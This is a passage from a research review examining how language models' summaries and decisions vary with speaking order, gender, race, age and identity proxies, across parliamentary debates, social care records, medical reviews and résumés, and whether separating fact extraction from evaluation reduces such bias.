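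*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models to explain their hiring decisions didn't consistently reduce gender bias either, and that it made them up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to questions that could elicit a gender stereotype, where the right answer was that the text didn't give enough information. Of the five open models they tested, Llama 3 8B gave the right answer more often on all four question sets, while the larger Qwen2.5 32B did worse on three of them.

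Many current models reason before answering by default. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) switched this reasoning on and off in three open 32-billion-parameter models. The models predicted income, reoffending or credit default from short profiles, in pairs that differed only in sex or race. The two predictions differed in 1.7% of 41,404 pairs without reasoning and in 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 differences and created 3,508.

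With reasoning, the average gap between groups grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one, never changing by more than 3.5 percentage points. An audit of averages would therefore have missed most of reasoning's effect. Pan and colleagues point out that the models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the new differences. But a long chain of reasoning may turn any small change of wording into a different answer, and comparing runs with and without reasoning doesn't show whether the differences come from this sensitivity to wording or from a reaction to sex or race.

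The result also limits what the newer hiring audits can show. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off, so the model's lack of an average gap may not hold for employers who leave reasoning on.

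## Parliamentary debates summarised speech by speech

When a language model summarises a long text in one call, the position of a passage can affect how much of it ends up in the summary. Eoghan Cunningham, James Cross and Derek Greene of University College Dublin tested whether splitting the task reduces this effect in summaries of European Parliament debates. Reading each speech separately and combining the results in two rounds made coverage more even across the debate for all five of their models. They masked nothing, because the summaries had to attribute opinions to named speakers, so the improvement came from splitting the task. It was limited to the effect of speaking order, and differences by language and political party remained.

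### Four ways to summarise a debate

The researchers sampled 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They chose these years because the Parliament later stopped translating its transcripts, and they wanted every debate both in its original mixture of languages and in official English translation. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model used four methods:

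- One pass: a single call reads the whole transcript and writes the summary.
- One pass with an instruction: the prompt adds "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary".
- One-level extraction: a separate call for each speech extracts the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals. Another call combines all these records into a summary.
- Two-level extraction: after the same extraction, four calls summarise all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals. A final call combines the four results.

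Five models summarised 50 debates, each in two language versions, using four methods, which produced 2,000 summaries. The four fields resemble an evidence record, but the last model call only merges what the speakers said, without judging it. The experiment therefore separates extraction from aggregation, not from evaluative synthesis.

### Reconstructing each speech from the summary

To find out how well a summary represents a speaker, the researchers gave the finished summary to another model, Qwen3 30B, and had it reconstruct that speaker's contribution. They then compared the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which converts words into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are in meaning. It has two components:

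- Recall: for each word in the speech, find the most similar word in the reconstruction, then average these similarities. Low recall means that the summary omitted much of the speech.
- Precision: do the same for each word in the reconstruction, looking for its best match in the speech. Low precision means that the summary attributes things to the speaker that the speech doesn't support.

The fidelity score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Scores are informative only when compared with each other, because a score isn't the percentage of a speech that the summary keeps.

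A three-line debate about office spending illustrates the method. John wants to buy more doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would prefer pastries.

| Summary | Scored against the whole debate | Scored speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

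When summaries are scored as a whole, the accurate paraphrase scores lower than a summary that swaps two people's opinions. Scoring by speaker puts the paraphrase ahead, but only by 0.06. The combined score also barely distinguishes the swap from the omission, so telling misrepresentation from omission requires looking at precision and recall separately.

Even then, precision is hard to interpret. If a summary never mentions a speaker, it can't misrepresent them, so the researchers set precision to 1 and recall to 0 for that speaker. A model that omits half the speakers will therefore look very precise.

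Three human annotators checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers, and 96% of their ratings were favourable. Reconstructions by other models gave similar scores, with correlations of at least 0.74. These checks support the reconstruction step, but they don't show that BERTScore detects when a summary misrepresents an argument.

A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) mapped which arguments supported or attacked each proposal in two debates and in one-pass summaries of them by Claude models. They used these maps to score how well supported each proposal was, with 0.5 meaning that support and opposition balanced. One proposal, to continue a programme for better regulation, scored 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's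 summary and 0.89 in Claude Haiku's. Haiku had kept three supporting arguments and only one opposing one, so a contested proposal appeared to have almost unanimous support. Whole-summary BERTScores hardly differed between the two models (0.82 to 0.84 across both debates).

Speaker-by-speaker recall would count the missing opponents as omissions but would not show that the omissions favoured one side. The argument maps are uncertain, because the model that produced them matched human coders on only 68% of test pairs.

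### How much the split evened out speaking order

The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the fidelity score μ from a speaker's place in the debate, x, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + γ + δx + θx²

The first three terms describe the one-pass summary. The last three describe how another method changes it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the one-pass coefficients are β₀ = −0.174, β₁ = −4.410 and β₂ = 3.311, which give these predictions:

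- Opening speaker: −0.174, a score of 0.457
- Mid-debate speaker: −0.174 − 4.410 × 0.5 + 3.311 × 0.25 = −1.551, a score of 0.175

With two-level extraction, γ = −0.319, δ = 2.637 and θ = −2.012. The opening speaker's score falls to 0.379 and the mid-debate speaker's rises to 0.258. The gap between them shrinks from 0.28 to 0.12, and about half of that reduction comes from the drop in the opening speaker's score.

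The same calculation gives the scores below for each of the five models when a speaker is at the start, middle or end of the debate.

| Model | One pass | One-level extraction | Two-level extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
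| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

Two-level extraction raises Sonnet's average predicted score over the whole debate from 0.23 to 0.28, so later speakers gain more than early ones lose. Haiku's average barely changes (0.21 to 0.22). Its summaries become more even mostly because they represent early speakers less well.

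The researchers write that extraction consistently reduces the advantage of early speakers and flattens the dip in the middle. Their coefficients support this for two levels of extraction but not for one. With one level, the changes were not statistically significant for the two Claude models, and were significant but in the wrong direction for Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Phi-4's mid-debate score stays at 0.08 while the last speaker's rises from 0.19 to 0.55, and Gemma 3 shows a milder version of this pattern. The 0.55 may be an artefact of fitting a simple curve, which is least reliable at the ends, but the dip clearly gets deeper. One-level extraction clearly helped only GPT-5, which had the smallest problem to begin with.

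A likely reason is that the combining call still reads about 25 records in a row, so position can matter again. In the two-level version, each first-round call reads only one field from every speech, and the last call reads just four short texts. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The instruction to give everyone equal attention had no significant effect on speaking-order bias in any model. With GPT-5 it made the summaries worse overall, lowering the opening speaker's predicted score from 0.50 to 0.32.

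Earlier experiments with both kinds of remedy had mixed results. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Sun and colleagues, 2023), models summarised long texts in blocks of about 1,500 words and then summarised the summaries. This helped with scientific papers but seemed to harm summaries of other texts. Asking GPT-3.5 to focus on the middle worked better. The Dublin researchers attribute their better results to dividing the debate by its content instead of at arbitrary points. That is plausible, but they did not test having models summarise each speech separately in free text, so the fixed fields may not have been necessary.

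### Is the middle of a debate simply less important?

The researchers couldn't shuffle the speeches, because speakers respond to each other. European Parliament debates usually open with the member who drafted the report and a representative of the European Commission, and a good summary might reasonably give them more space. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues make a similar argument about summaries in general in *Not Lost After All* (2025). They matched summary sentences to source sentences by meaning instead of shared words and found that five models used all parts of a text better than earlier studies had suggested. They attribute most of the remaining unevenness to how documents are organised.

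Some effect of position remains where shuffling is possible. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed) to Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible orders and asked for an overview that fairly represented all sides. An article's BERTScore was 0.021 to 0.038 higher when it came first than when it came second or third. These differences are small, and neither word overlap nor a measure of factual support changed significantly.

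Newer models also seem less sensitive to position, at least when they look for a single fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points between positions, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. An earlier test had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the variation further. Finding one answer is easier than deciding what to leave out of a short summary, so the result may not apply to summaries. But it fits the parliamentary figures, where GPT-5's dip was by far the smallest relative to its scores.

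None of this undermines the comparison between methods, since they all summarised the same speeches in the same order. But more even coverage may not be fairer, because the opening speakers may have deserved some of the space they lost under two-level extraction.

### Why language and party differences remained

In a one-pass summary, what the model keeps of speech number k can depend on the speech, on all the other speeches, and on k itself. With separate extraction, the record for that speech is

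rₖ = E(sₖ)

where sₖ is the text of the speech and E is the extraction call. The position k has no effect on the record, because every speech is the only one in its call. Position can affect the result only later, when a model combines the records.

However, sₖ includes the speech's language and political content. If the extractor tends to miss arguments in Hungarian or drop those of one party, it will do so just as readily when it reads the speech alone. Separate calls remove only the influence of the surrounding text.

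The results mostly fit this reasoning. The two Claude models represented English speakers more faithfully than speakers of other languages, and extraction brought no evident improvement except for Haiku with languages classed as moderately common by their number of Wikipedia articles. In the two small models, mid-debate scores were too low for any language difference to show.

The summariser may not be responsible for the whole language gap, because the gap also appeared when the models summarised the official English translations and never had to understand the original language. The translations may have lost some content, especially since the Parliament often translated through a third language. The scoring could also contribute, because it compares an English reconstruction with the original speech using a multilingual model that is less reliable for languages with little training data.

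Separating extraction from evaluation revealed a difference between political parties that one-pass summaries had hidden. Phi-4's one-pass summaries left out so many speakers that the researchers couldn't measure any party effect. Once extraction had evened out its coverage, its summaries represented left-of-centre speakers better than others. The Claude models had a similar bias, and their recall scores show that it came from omission, since their summaries left out more of what other speakers had said.

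*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared translations of European Parliament speeches and found better quality for the large parties of both left and right than for outsider parties. This is separate evidence that party differences can arise before any speeches are combined. The summaries showed a left-of-centre advantage instead, so the two effects may have different causes.

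The combining step can introduce its own bias even if every record is perfect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. All the models were worse at representing the opinions of participants who believed they were in the minority. A model that condenses many records has to drop something, and uncommon views are an obvious candidate.

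### What this means for demographic bias

The parliamentary experiment shows that splitting the task can reduce the unfair influence of speaking order on a summary. Because speaking order is not a demographic attribute, the experiment does not show that splitting reduces the influence of gender, race or age. Of the three characteristics, language is the closest to a demographic one because it often indicates national origin, but splitting brought little or no benefit for it.

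The researchers also didn't test whether reading a different summary changed any reader's decisions. A summary with a higher fidelity score might not change how someone votes or what they think of a speaker.

The experiment also did not include anything like a name swap. Each speaker gave a different speech, so the party differences could partly reflect how clearly people spoke or how much they said about the matter under debate. Presenting the same speech under different party labels would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the speech. Gender needs a separate test. In the conference abstract *Machine Minds and Political Divides*, Greene, Cross and Greene propose that AI summaries of parliamentary speeches amplify gender stereotypes, but they give no figures.

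In hiring, the closest parallel to a debate is a batch of applications in one prompt. If a clinic pastes in 25 résumés and Denise Reed's is the thirteenth, the model might summarise hers less fully than the first. Extracting facts from each résumé in a separate call would prevent that. It could also indirectly reduce demographic bias if the clinic sorts applications by surname, since surnames often indicate ethnic origin. But the extractor would still see each applicant's name, which could itself bias the extraction.

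## Care records in which the facts kept depend on gender

A separate extraction step helps only if it extracts the same facts whoever the document describes. In the résumé experiment, the factual sentences stayed largely accurate under all eight names, but the researchers didn't track which facts each summary kept. The best evidence that gender can affect which facts are kept comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had four models summarise the same care records twice, once with the person described as a man and once as a woman. Google's Gemma mentioned men's health problems more often and more directly than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference.

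All of these were single-pass summaries. They show what a model leaves out when nobody specifies what it has to keep.

### Gender-swapped records

Rickman, of the London School of Economics, used 200- to 500-word descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in one London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman dropped records that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 then rewrote each remaining record for the other gender, turning "Mrs Smith" into "Mr Smith". Rickman kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting words like "man" and "woman". That left records of 617 people, with an average age of 82.5.

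Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B date from 2024. For comparison, Rickman added two models from 2019, BART and T5. Each model summarised both versions of every record at six length limits, which makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

Rickman compared the summaries in three ways:

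- Sentiment: two programs, Regard and SiEBERT, scored how positive each summary was, from 0 to 1.
- Themes: Rickman counted words from four lists, covering physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language such as "dirty" or "rude".
- Single words: Rickman tested which words appeared significantly more often for one gender.

Both versions of a record contain the listed words equally often, so any consistent difference in the counts must come from the model that wrote the summaries.

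### More health terms for men

| Words counted | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Difference | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | +4.7% | 13,696 | 13,618 | −0.6% |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8.1% | 2,930 | 2,912 | −0.6% |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | +9.9% | 1,854 | 1,844 | −0.5% |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 0.0% | 14,958 | 14,767 | −1.3% |

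Gemma's first three differences are statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's are. Of the two older models, only BART has a significant difference. It used 5.7% more subjective words for men.

The frequency of some individual words differed much more by gender. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. But it wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so even "unable" appeared in at most about a tenth of the summaries for men.

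The largest difference was in how Gemma opened its summaries. It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" and a man's with one like "Mr Smith has care needs". The longer opening leaves fewer words for the rest of a summary of limited length, which may be one reason fewer of the women's health problems were included, though Rickman didn't test this.

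Gemma's summaries were also slightly more positive about women, by 0.007 on Regard and 0.042 on SiEBERT. A more positive summary would usually help a job applicant, but it can harm someone who needs social care, because councils allocate care according to need and a positive summary understates that need. An auditor who looked only for negative language about women would have concluded that Gemma favoured them.

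Rickman did not measure decoding noise, but it is unlikely to explain a consistent difference across thousands of summaries. When Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 synthetic case notes, Gemma's summaries again mentioned physical and mental health more for men, and Llama 3's again showed no significant difference.

The finding of no gender bias in Llama 3 is less conclusive. All the measures are totals or averages, so they would miss symmetric instability, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Nghiem and colleagues found this instability in the evaluative sentences of the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B.

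### Omitted needs and softened wording

Rickman distinguishes between inclusion bias, where summaries contain different facts, and linguistic bias, where they put the same facts in different words. BART and T5 mostly showed inclusion bias, and Gemma showed both. Word counts can't separate the two, because the count of health terms falls whether a summary replaces "delirium" with a vague phrase or leaves the illness out. Comparing pairs of Gemma's summaries makes the distinction clearer.

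| Man's summary | Woman's summary | What changed | Would a required field catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a fall, treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 | After a fall, had "subsequent health complications" | Three diagnoses omitted | Yes, under diagnoses |
| Had a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck | Has a "current situation" and healthcare needs | Injury omitted | Yes, under injuries |
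| Is underweight, and his GP told him to eat more | Has "ongoing issues with inadequate food intake" | Low weight omitted, eating problem kept | Yes, under weight |
| Has a "complex medical history" of three named conditions | Has a "medical history" of the same three conditions | Wording softened | No, the diagnoses are the same |
| Is "unable to meet his needs at home" | "Requires assistance" with daily living | Wording softened, perhaps also the degree of need | Only if the field has fixed answers |

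In the first three rows, Gemma could have invented the man's details instead of omitting the woman's. To check, Rickman searched every summary for any of 54 medical terms that were missing from its source. Out of about 1.6 million opportunities, the four models added such a term 18 times. So when only the man's summary names a diagnosis, the diagnosis was almost certainly in the record, and Gemma left it out for the woman. Rickman doesn't report how often each gender lost a diagnosis, so the size of the omission problem is unknown.

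A separate extraction step with required fields would help most with the first three rows, because a missing weight or injury would leave a visible blank. A list field protects less well, because a list with two of three diagnoses looks complete. Asking about each common condition separately would be safer.

Softened wording is partly a matter for the evaluation step. No field asks whether a medical history is "complex", so the word disappears from the record and the evaluator decides what the three conditions amount to. For daily tasks, the schema could offer fixed answers such as "manages alone", "needs help" and "cannot do". The extractor would still have to choose between them, and gender could affect that choice. (The man's version isn't always the more informative one. In one pair, Gemma calls the man "a disabled individual" and the woman "a wheelchair user".)

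Rickman did not have social workers read the summaries and decide how much help each person should get. Rickman expects that meeting the person would correct some false impressions but not all. According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, and it is unclear which models. The results for the 2024 version of Gemma may not apply to later versions.

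### Demographic facts that a summary has to keep

Gender should not affect which of a person's needs a care summary mentions. But some demographic facts are relevant, such as age when a drug is safe for adults but dangerous for children. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep this information when they summarise medical research. They collected 44 systematic reviews (papers that bring together the existing studies on a question), each covering only children, only adults or only older adults. For each review, a model summarised the abstracts of the included studies, and the researchers compared its summary with the published review.

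For the comparison they devised the Demographic Salience Score. If G is the set of age terms in the published review and S the set in the model's summary, then

retention = |S ∩ G| / |G|

unsupported share = (terms in S that match nothing in G) / |S|

The researchers weighted the terms equally, so the score is retention minus the unsupported share, minus a penalty for exceeding the length limit. Negative scores count as zero. For reviews about adults, GPT-4.1 Nano scored 0.81 − 0.12 = 0.69. Longformer, an older model for long scientific texts, scored 0.45 − 0.18 = 0.27.

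| Share of age terms kept | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Longformer | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

All three models kept the fewest age terms for adults. The three groups consist of different reviews, only 14 or 15 in each, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap. The score also counts an age detail as unsupported if the published review doesn't mention it, even when the model copied it correctly from one of the studies.

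The researchers also tested a second version of the prompt that named the age group and asked the model to keep it in mind, but this did not reliably help. For adults, Qwen's retention rose from 0.78 to 0.93, while GPT-4.1 Nano's fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Qwen also added more unsupported terms for children and adults, but the size of that increase is uncertain because its reported unsupported share exceeded 1, which is impossible under the definition.

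A required field for the age of the people studied would be more direct than a reminder, although Aghaebe and colleagues didn't test one. Whoever writes a schema has to decide which demographic facts count as evidence for the decision. For example, age is relevant to a record about medication but not to hiring a clinic manager.

### Life stories with race and gender stated

Stating someone's race and gender can also change what a model presents as important in their life. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, used interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B) summarised each interview and listed the person's core values, such as family or resilience. They did this five times with no description of the narrator and five times with a sentence identifying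 the narrator as, for example, a Black woman. For each value and each group of narrators, the researchers calculated

shift = share of narrators given the value with the description − share given it without

A narrator counts as having been given a value if it appears in any of the five summaries.

With the description, Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. The interviews had not changed, so what the narrators said can't explain the shifts.

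Subbiah and colleagues tested 20 values for four groups and three models at the 5% level, so chance alone could produce a dozen significant shifts. The agreement between all three models about Black men is harder to attribute to chance. They acknowledge that many of the differences are small. They also never gave a narrator a false description, such as calling a white man Black, so they can't fully separate the effect of race from the effect of adding a sentence.

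Core values are evaluations, and the study provides less evidence about which facts the models kept. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and noticed that the summaries often left out or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. A summary of another didn't mention that the narrator had been sexually abused as a child, although she talked about it at length. The psychologists also rated omissions directly, but they had misunderstood which part of the interview the summaries covered, so Subbiah and colleagues discarded those ratings. It is therefore unknown whether the models omit such events more often for one group.

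A required field for deaths and traumatic events would have exposed both omissions. Required fields would help much less with the list of values, because careful readers could disagree about which values a life story expresses.

### Counting omissions

The best argument for a separate extraction step is that auditors can count the facts missing from its output. Tone is much harder to audit. Rickman started with three sentiment programs but dropped one because it scored the original records differently when only the gender changed. The other two barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.09.

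With fixed fields, an auditor can compare the two versions of each record by counting. Suppose there are n records. For a given field, m is the number of records in which the extractor fills it only in the man's version, and w is the number in which it does so only in the woman's. Then

directional gap = (m − w) / n

total disagreement = (m + w) / n

Suppose there are 600 care records, each with a male and a female version, and the extractor has a field for recent falls. If it fills the field only for the man in 30 records and only for the woman in 12, the directional gap is 3% and the total disagreement is 7%. The disagreement would suggest an effect of gender only if it exceeded the amount expected from decoding noise.

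Comparing the two versions does not reveal facts that the extractor drops from both. Finding those requires a check against the source, which models do poorly when the output is free text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) created pairs of clinical notes in which one note had a single error, then asked model judges to assess each note against the consultation transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the notes apart when the error was an added or altered statement, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

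The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes. It worked poorly when a fact omitted from one part of the note appeared in another. A schema should make the task easier by supplying the list in advance, but Fox and colleagues didn't test one.

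*OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) does without such a list. Its program learns from older summaries which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include, then flags similar sentences that a model's summary doesn't cover. This costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. If clinicians used to leave out women's symptoms, however, the program will learn to treat those symptoms as unimportant, so it can miss the same demographic bias in a model's summary.

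### Tests of extraction with fixed fields

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an extractor with fixed fields omits more facts for one demographic group than another. The closest studies measure other kinds of error, but they give reason to doubt that fixed fields make extraction neutral.

In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health in electronic health records* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024), models labelled sentences with six kinds of social circumstance, including employment, housing and social support. Adding a word for the patient's race, ethnicity or gender changed ChatGPT's labels in 21.5% of sentences, and those of smaller models trained on the task in 14.3%. ChatGPT changed its labels more often when the added word was female than when it was male. A changed label may be an omission, an addition or a switch between categories. Some changes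 may also have happened with any added word, since the comparison sentences had none.

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied facts that models add when classifying a patient's drug use as current, past, or "none or unknown". Among patients who drank alcohol but had no recorded drug use, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly reported drug use for 71% of men and 54% of women. With three worked examples in the prompt, the rates fell to 53% and 37%, but the gap stayed about the same. Qwen 72B, given the same kind of examples, made the error more often for women (68%) than for men (61%).

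These were real notes about different people, not gender-swapped pairs, so the men's notes may have been more misleading. The percentages also imply a sample of only 104 men and 41 women, so the gap for Llama when given no examples is borderline statistically significant. Still, the errors show that a fixed field can hold a false value as easily as a sentence can. A checker that required a supporting passage for every value should catch many of these errors.

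*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that comes closer to separating extraction from evaluation. One step records whether each of 13 symptoms is present, and another rates its severity. With the largest model, precision (the share of reported findings that were correct) was 0.95 for both men and women. This suggests that false additions were similarly rare for both, but precision doesn't measure omissions, and the test set had only 29 patients.

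Privacy rules can prevent comparisons between demographic groups. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) describes extracting conditions common in old age from hospital records. The researchers couldn't compare results by sex, ethnicity or age because the organisations that controlled the data did not let them link the documents to patients' identities.

Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that the same facts reach the reader. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, fixed tables of facts about 400 people. A statistical model had turned these people down for credit, a promotion or a place at law school, or assigned them to remedial classes. The prompt named the three facts that had mattered most and asked the language model to explain the decision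 to the person. When the table included attributes such as gender, race or age, the language models explained less to some disadvantaged groups or described their cases more negatively.

Withholding those attributes removed most of these differences. Accuracy still differed between groups because some of the remaining facts, which were more common in some groups than in others, led the models to make plausible but false statements. Using a more faithful model removed this difference in accuracy. A split pipeline can therefore lose facts at two stages, when the extractor reads the document and when the evaluator writes about a record that still reveals who the person is.

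## Keeping identity out of the evaluation step

An evaluator can't react to a name it never receives, and masking can withhold the name without separating fact extraction from evaluation. The experiments with masked summaries and redacted calls separated the two steps and also hid the person's identity. When identity stayed visible, as in the fact lists of Tamkin and colleagues, bias shrank only a little. On this evidence, hiding identity probably accounts for most of the reduction in bias.

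Masking the name on a résumé still leaves other clues to identity, such as languages, clubs and hobbies. These proxies matter if a model can infer a candidate's demographic group from them and its decisions change as a result.

### Languages, clubs and hobbies

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions on résumés without names. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each of 100 Singapore job advertisements, covering 20 occupations. Every résumé had a small weakness, such as a missing secondary skill, so that scores had room to rise. The researchers then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One Chinese man's section lists Mandarin, the robotics club, volunteer electronics repair and building custom PCs. One Malay woman's lists Malay, traditional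 dance, teaching dance to children and performing at weddings. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, which gave 4,000 résumés in addition to the 100 neutral ones without the section.

Models identified the groups with average F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, where 1 is perfect. The table shows which details Gemini 3 Flash needed to identify them.

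| Details in the résumé | F1, ethnicity | F1, gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

A model that always guessed the same ethnicity would score 0.10, so the neutral résumés revealed almost nothing. Gemini could identify ethnicity from languages alone, while its guesses about gender improved gradually as weak clues accumulated. However, deleting the languages line might not hide ethnicity. The researchers always removed that line last, so they did not test whether Gemini could guess ethnicity from "mosque volunteering" or an Indian classical dance without it. People can make the same inferences. After seeing all four kinds of detail, 32 volunteers scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

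### From inference to decisions

Tan and colleagues used 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to measure the effect on decisions. In direct comparisons, a model chose between a résumé with the added section and the neutral one for the same job, once in each order. Ties counted as half a win, so every group would have a win rate of 50% if the added section made no difference.

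For shortlisting, the model scored each résumé separately on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers calculated the share of jobs in which at least one of a group's five résumés got the highest score for that job. If the added section did not affect the scores, all 41 résumés for a job would tie and every group's share would be 100%.

| Average over 18 models | No reasons requested | Reasons requested | Models that improved / worsened with reasons |
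|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, gap between highest and lowest group | 6.5 points | 7.2 points | 9 / 9 |
| Direct comparison, distance from a 50% win rate | 10 points | 11 points | 6 / 12 |
| Shortlisting, gap between highest and lowest group | 6.3 points | 7.2 points | 8 / 10 |
| Shortlisting, share of jobs with a top score | 30% | 24% | 9 / 9 |

In direct comparisons, simply adding the section changed the win rate by more than the gap between the most and least favoured groups. Much of the effect therefore came from the presence of extra content.

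Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups. The order of the groups is stronger evidence, because the models' rankings agreed far more than chance would produce (0.42 to 0.73, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Chinese men ranked highest, with an average rank of 1.32 out of 8 in direct comparisons and 2.25 in shortlisting. Indian applicants ranked lowest in direct comparisons, and Malay women ranked lowest in shortlisting. Within each ethnicity, men ranked above women in shortlisting, but Indian and Malay women ranked above the men in direct comparisons. But all 18 models received the same five sets of details for each group, so the agreement may reflect particular hobbies rather than the groups themselves.

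Tan and colleagues' results show that asking for a short explanation before the verdict does not reliably reduce bias. They write that it may amplify bias, and the average worsened on all four measures. But on three of them, about as many models improved as worsened, and no test found a consistent direction, so the results do not show that explanations do harm.

No model in this experiment worked from an evidence record. A schema limited to the job's requirements would have excluded most of the added details, but so would deleting the section. The admissions study by Isley and colleagues gives some reason to prefer the schema, because a statistical model predicted gender less accurately from their rubric scores than from masked applications.

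### Proxies that the model adds

A model given someone's gender can also create proxies for it as it writes. *Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in PNAS in November 2026, had six models each write 60 résumés for each of 98 US occupations, or 35,280 in total. The prompts varied the applicant's gender and kept the other conditions the same. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*). The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties.

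The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess which gender the prompt had specified, and it was right 81% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that this figure applies to model-generated text and doesn't measure how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender.

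Masking the document before extraction is safer than masking the summary afterward, because the only identity cues the extractor then receives are the proxies already in the source. Huijzer and Chen masked each summary after a model with access to the person's identity had written it. The decisions in their study showed almost no average bias, but the Bocconi result shows how a writer's stereotypes could survive that kind of masking.

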